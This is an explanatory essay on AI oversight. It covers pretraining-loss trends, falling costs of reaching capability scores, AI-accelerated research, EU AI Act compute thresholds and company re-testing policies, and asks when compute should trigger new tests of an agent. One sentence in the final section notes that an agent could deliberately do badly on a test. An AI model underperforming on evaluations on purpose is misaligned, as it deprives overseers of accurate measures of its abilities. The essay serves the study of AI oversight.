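Developers can measure a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, before they train it to solve problems or use tools. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on the same private code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in 2022–2025.

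OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss and other measurements to set common limits. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

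The loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend, but two general indexes of AI capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If they are right, two models with the same loss could gain very different amounts from ten times as much run-time compute, so an overseer would still have to test both at several levels of compute.

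### Why the same compute achieves more each year

Computing power is an incomplete warning sign because better methods can raise an agent's performance without more of it. An agent might reach a dangerous level after a software update, with no hardware purchase for overseers to notice. It may already have enough computing power for a method that nobody has found yet, as with hardware overhang in chess.

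Falling prices give a rough idea of how fast this happens. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

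The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest when the score had only just been reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If an overseer finds that only an agent with a very large budget can carry out some attack, there may therefore be little time before much smaller budgets are enough.

Better methods account for only part of these price falls. Chips also get cheaper, and companies may cut their profit margins as competitors catch up. Other measures show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices for 3,208 models fell by about half each year after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu's index is probably a better guide to what a typical customer pays. For an overseer, the cheapest route to a given score matters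 more, because an agent trying to do more with a limited budget would look for it.

AI systems may also be improving the methods themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If an overseer fitted a curve to older models, it would leave out this acceleration.

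### What the rules cover

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is not capable enough to pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on factors such as its abilities or its number of users.

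The total includes computation that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but not the computation that customers or agents later use to run it. Someone could therefore run a released model with a thousand times its usual computation without bringing the total any closer to the threshold.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, covers more. Companies that sign it commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also set trigger points for lighter tests between full evaluations, and the code lists training compute and inference compute as possible triggers. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long, repeated runs. But the code sets no minimum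 number of tokens and no multiple at which to test again, so two companies could follow it and test at very different budgets.

Companies' own early policies did set multiples, for what they called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

| Policy | When to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | At every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | At every sixfold increase, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
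| Anthropic, October 2024 | At a fourfold increase in risk-relevant areas, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

OpenAI dropped its fixed multiple when it revised its policy in 2025. None of the three multiples applied to run-time compute. Evaluators had to consider run-time compute only when deciding how hard to try to draw out a model's full abilities during a test.

### Should compute thresholds trigger oversight?

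The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can calculate the total compute before they train a model, when nobody can test it yet. Training above the threshold also requires large numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than a new algorithm. A threshold spares small developers the expense of safety tests that their models are very unlikely to need. It also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, whereas an agent could deliberately do badly on a test.

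Critics can reply that a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. A model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 10^24 two years later, and regulators would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk. Effective compute corrects for this, but developers have to measure how much their methods have improved to calculate it, so it loses some of the simplicity that made a threshold attractive. A single total also doesn't show which abilities a model has, and extra compute can affect different abilities differently, as the results for HealthBench and FrontierMath show.

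These objections are strongest against using a threshold to decide that a model is safe. They matter less if crossing the threshold only triggers a test, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than an undetected dangerous ability. Thresholds leave a more serious gap around run-time compute, which can change what an agent does long after its developers finish testing it.

An overseer could close part of that gap by requiring a new test before an agent goes beyond the forecast's trusted range. In the invented example, the agent would need a new test before using more than 16 million tokens on a task. The overseer would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the model or its tools changed, even if the budget stayed the same.
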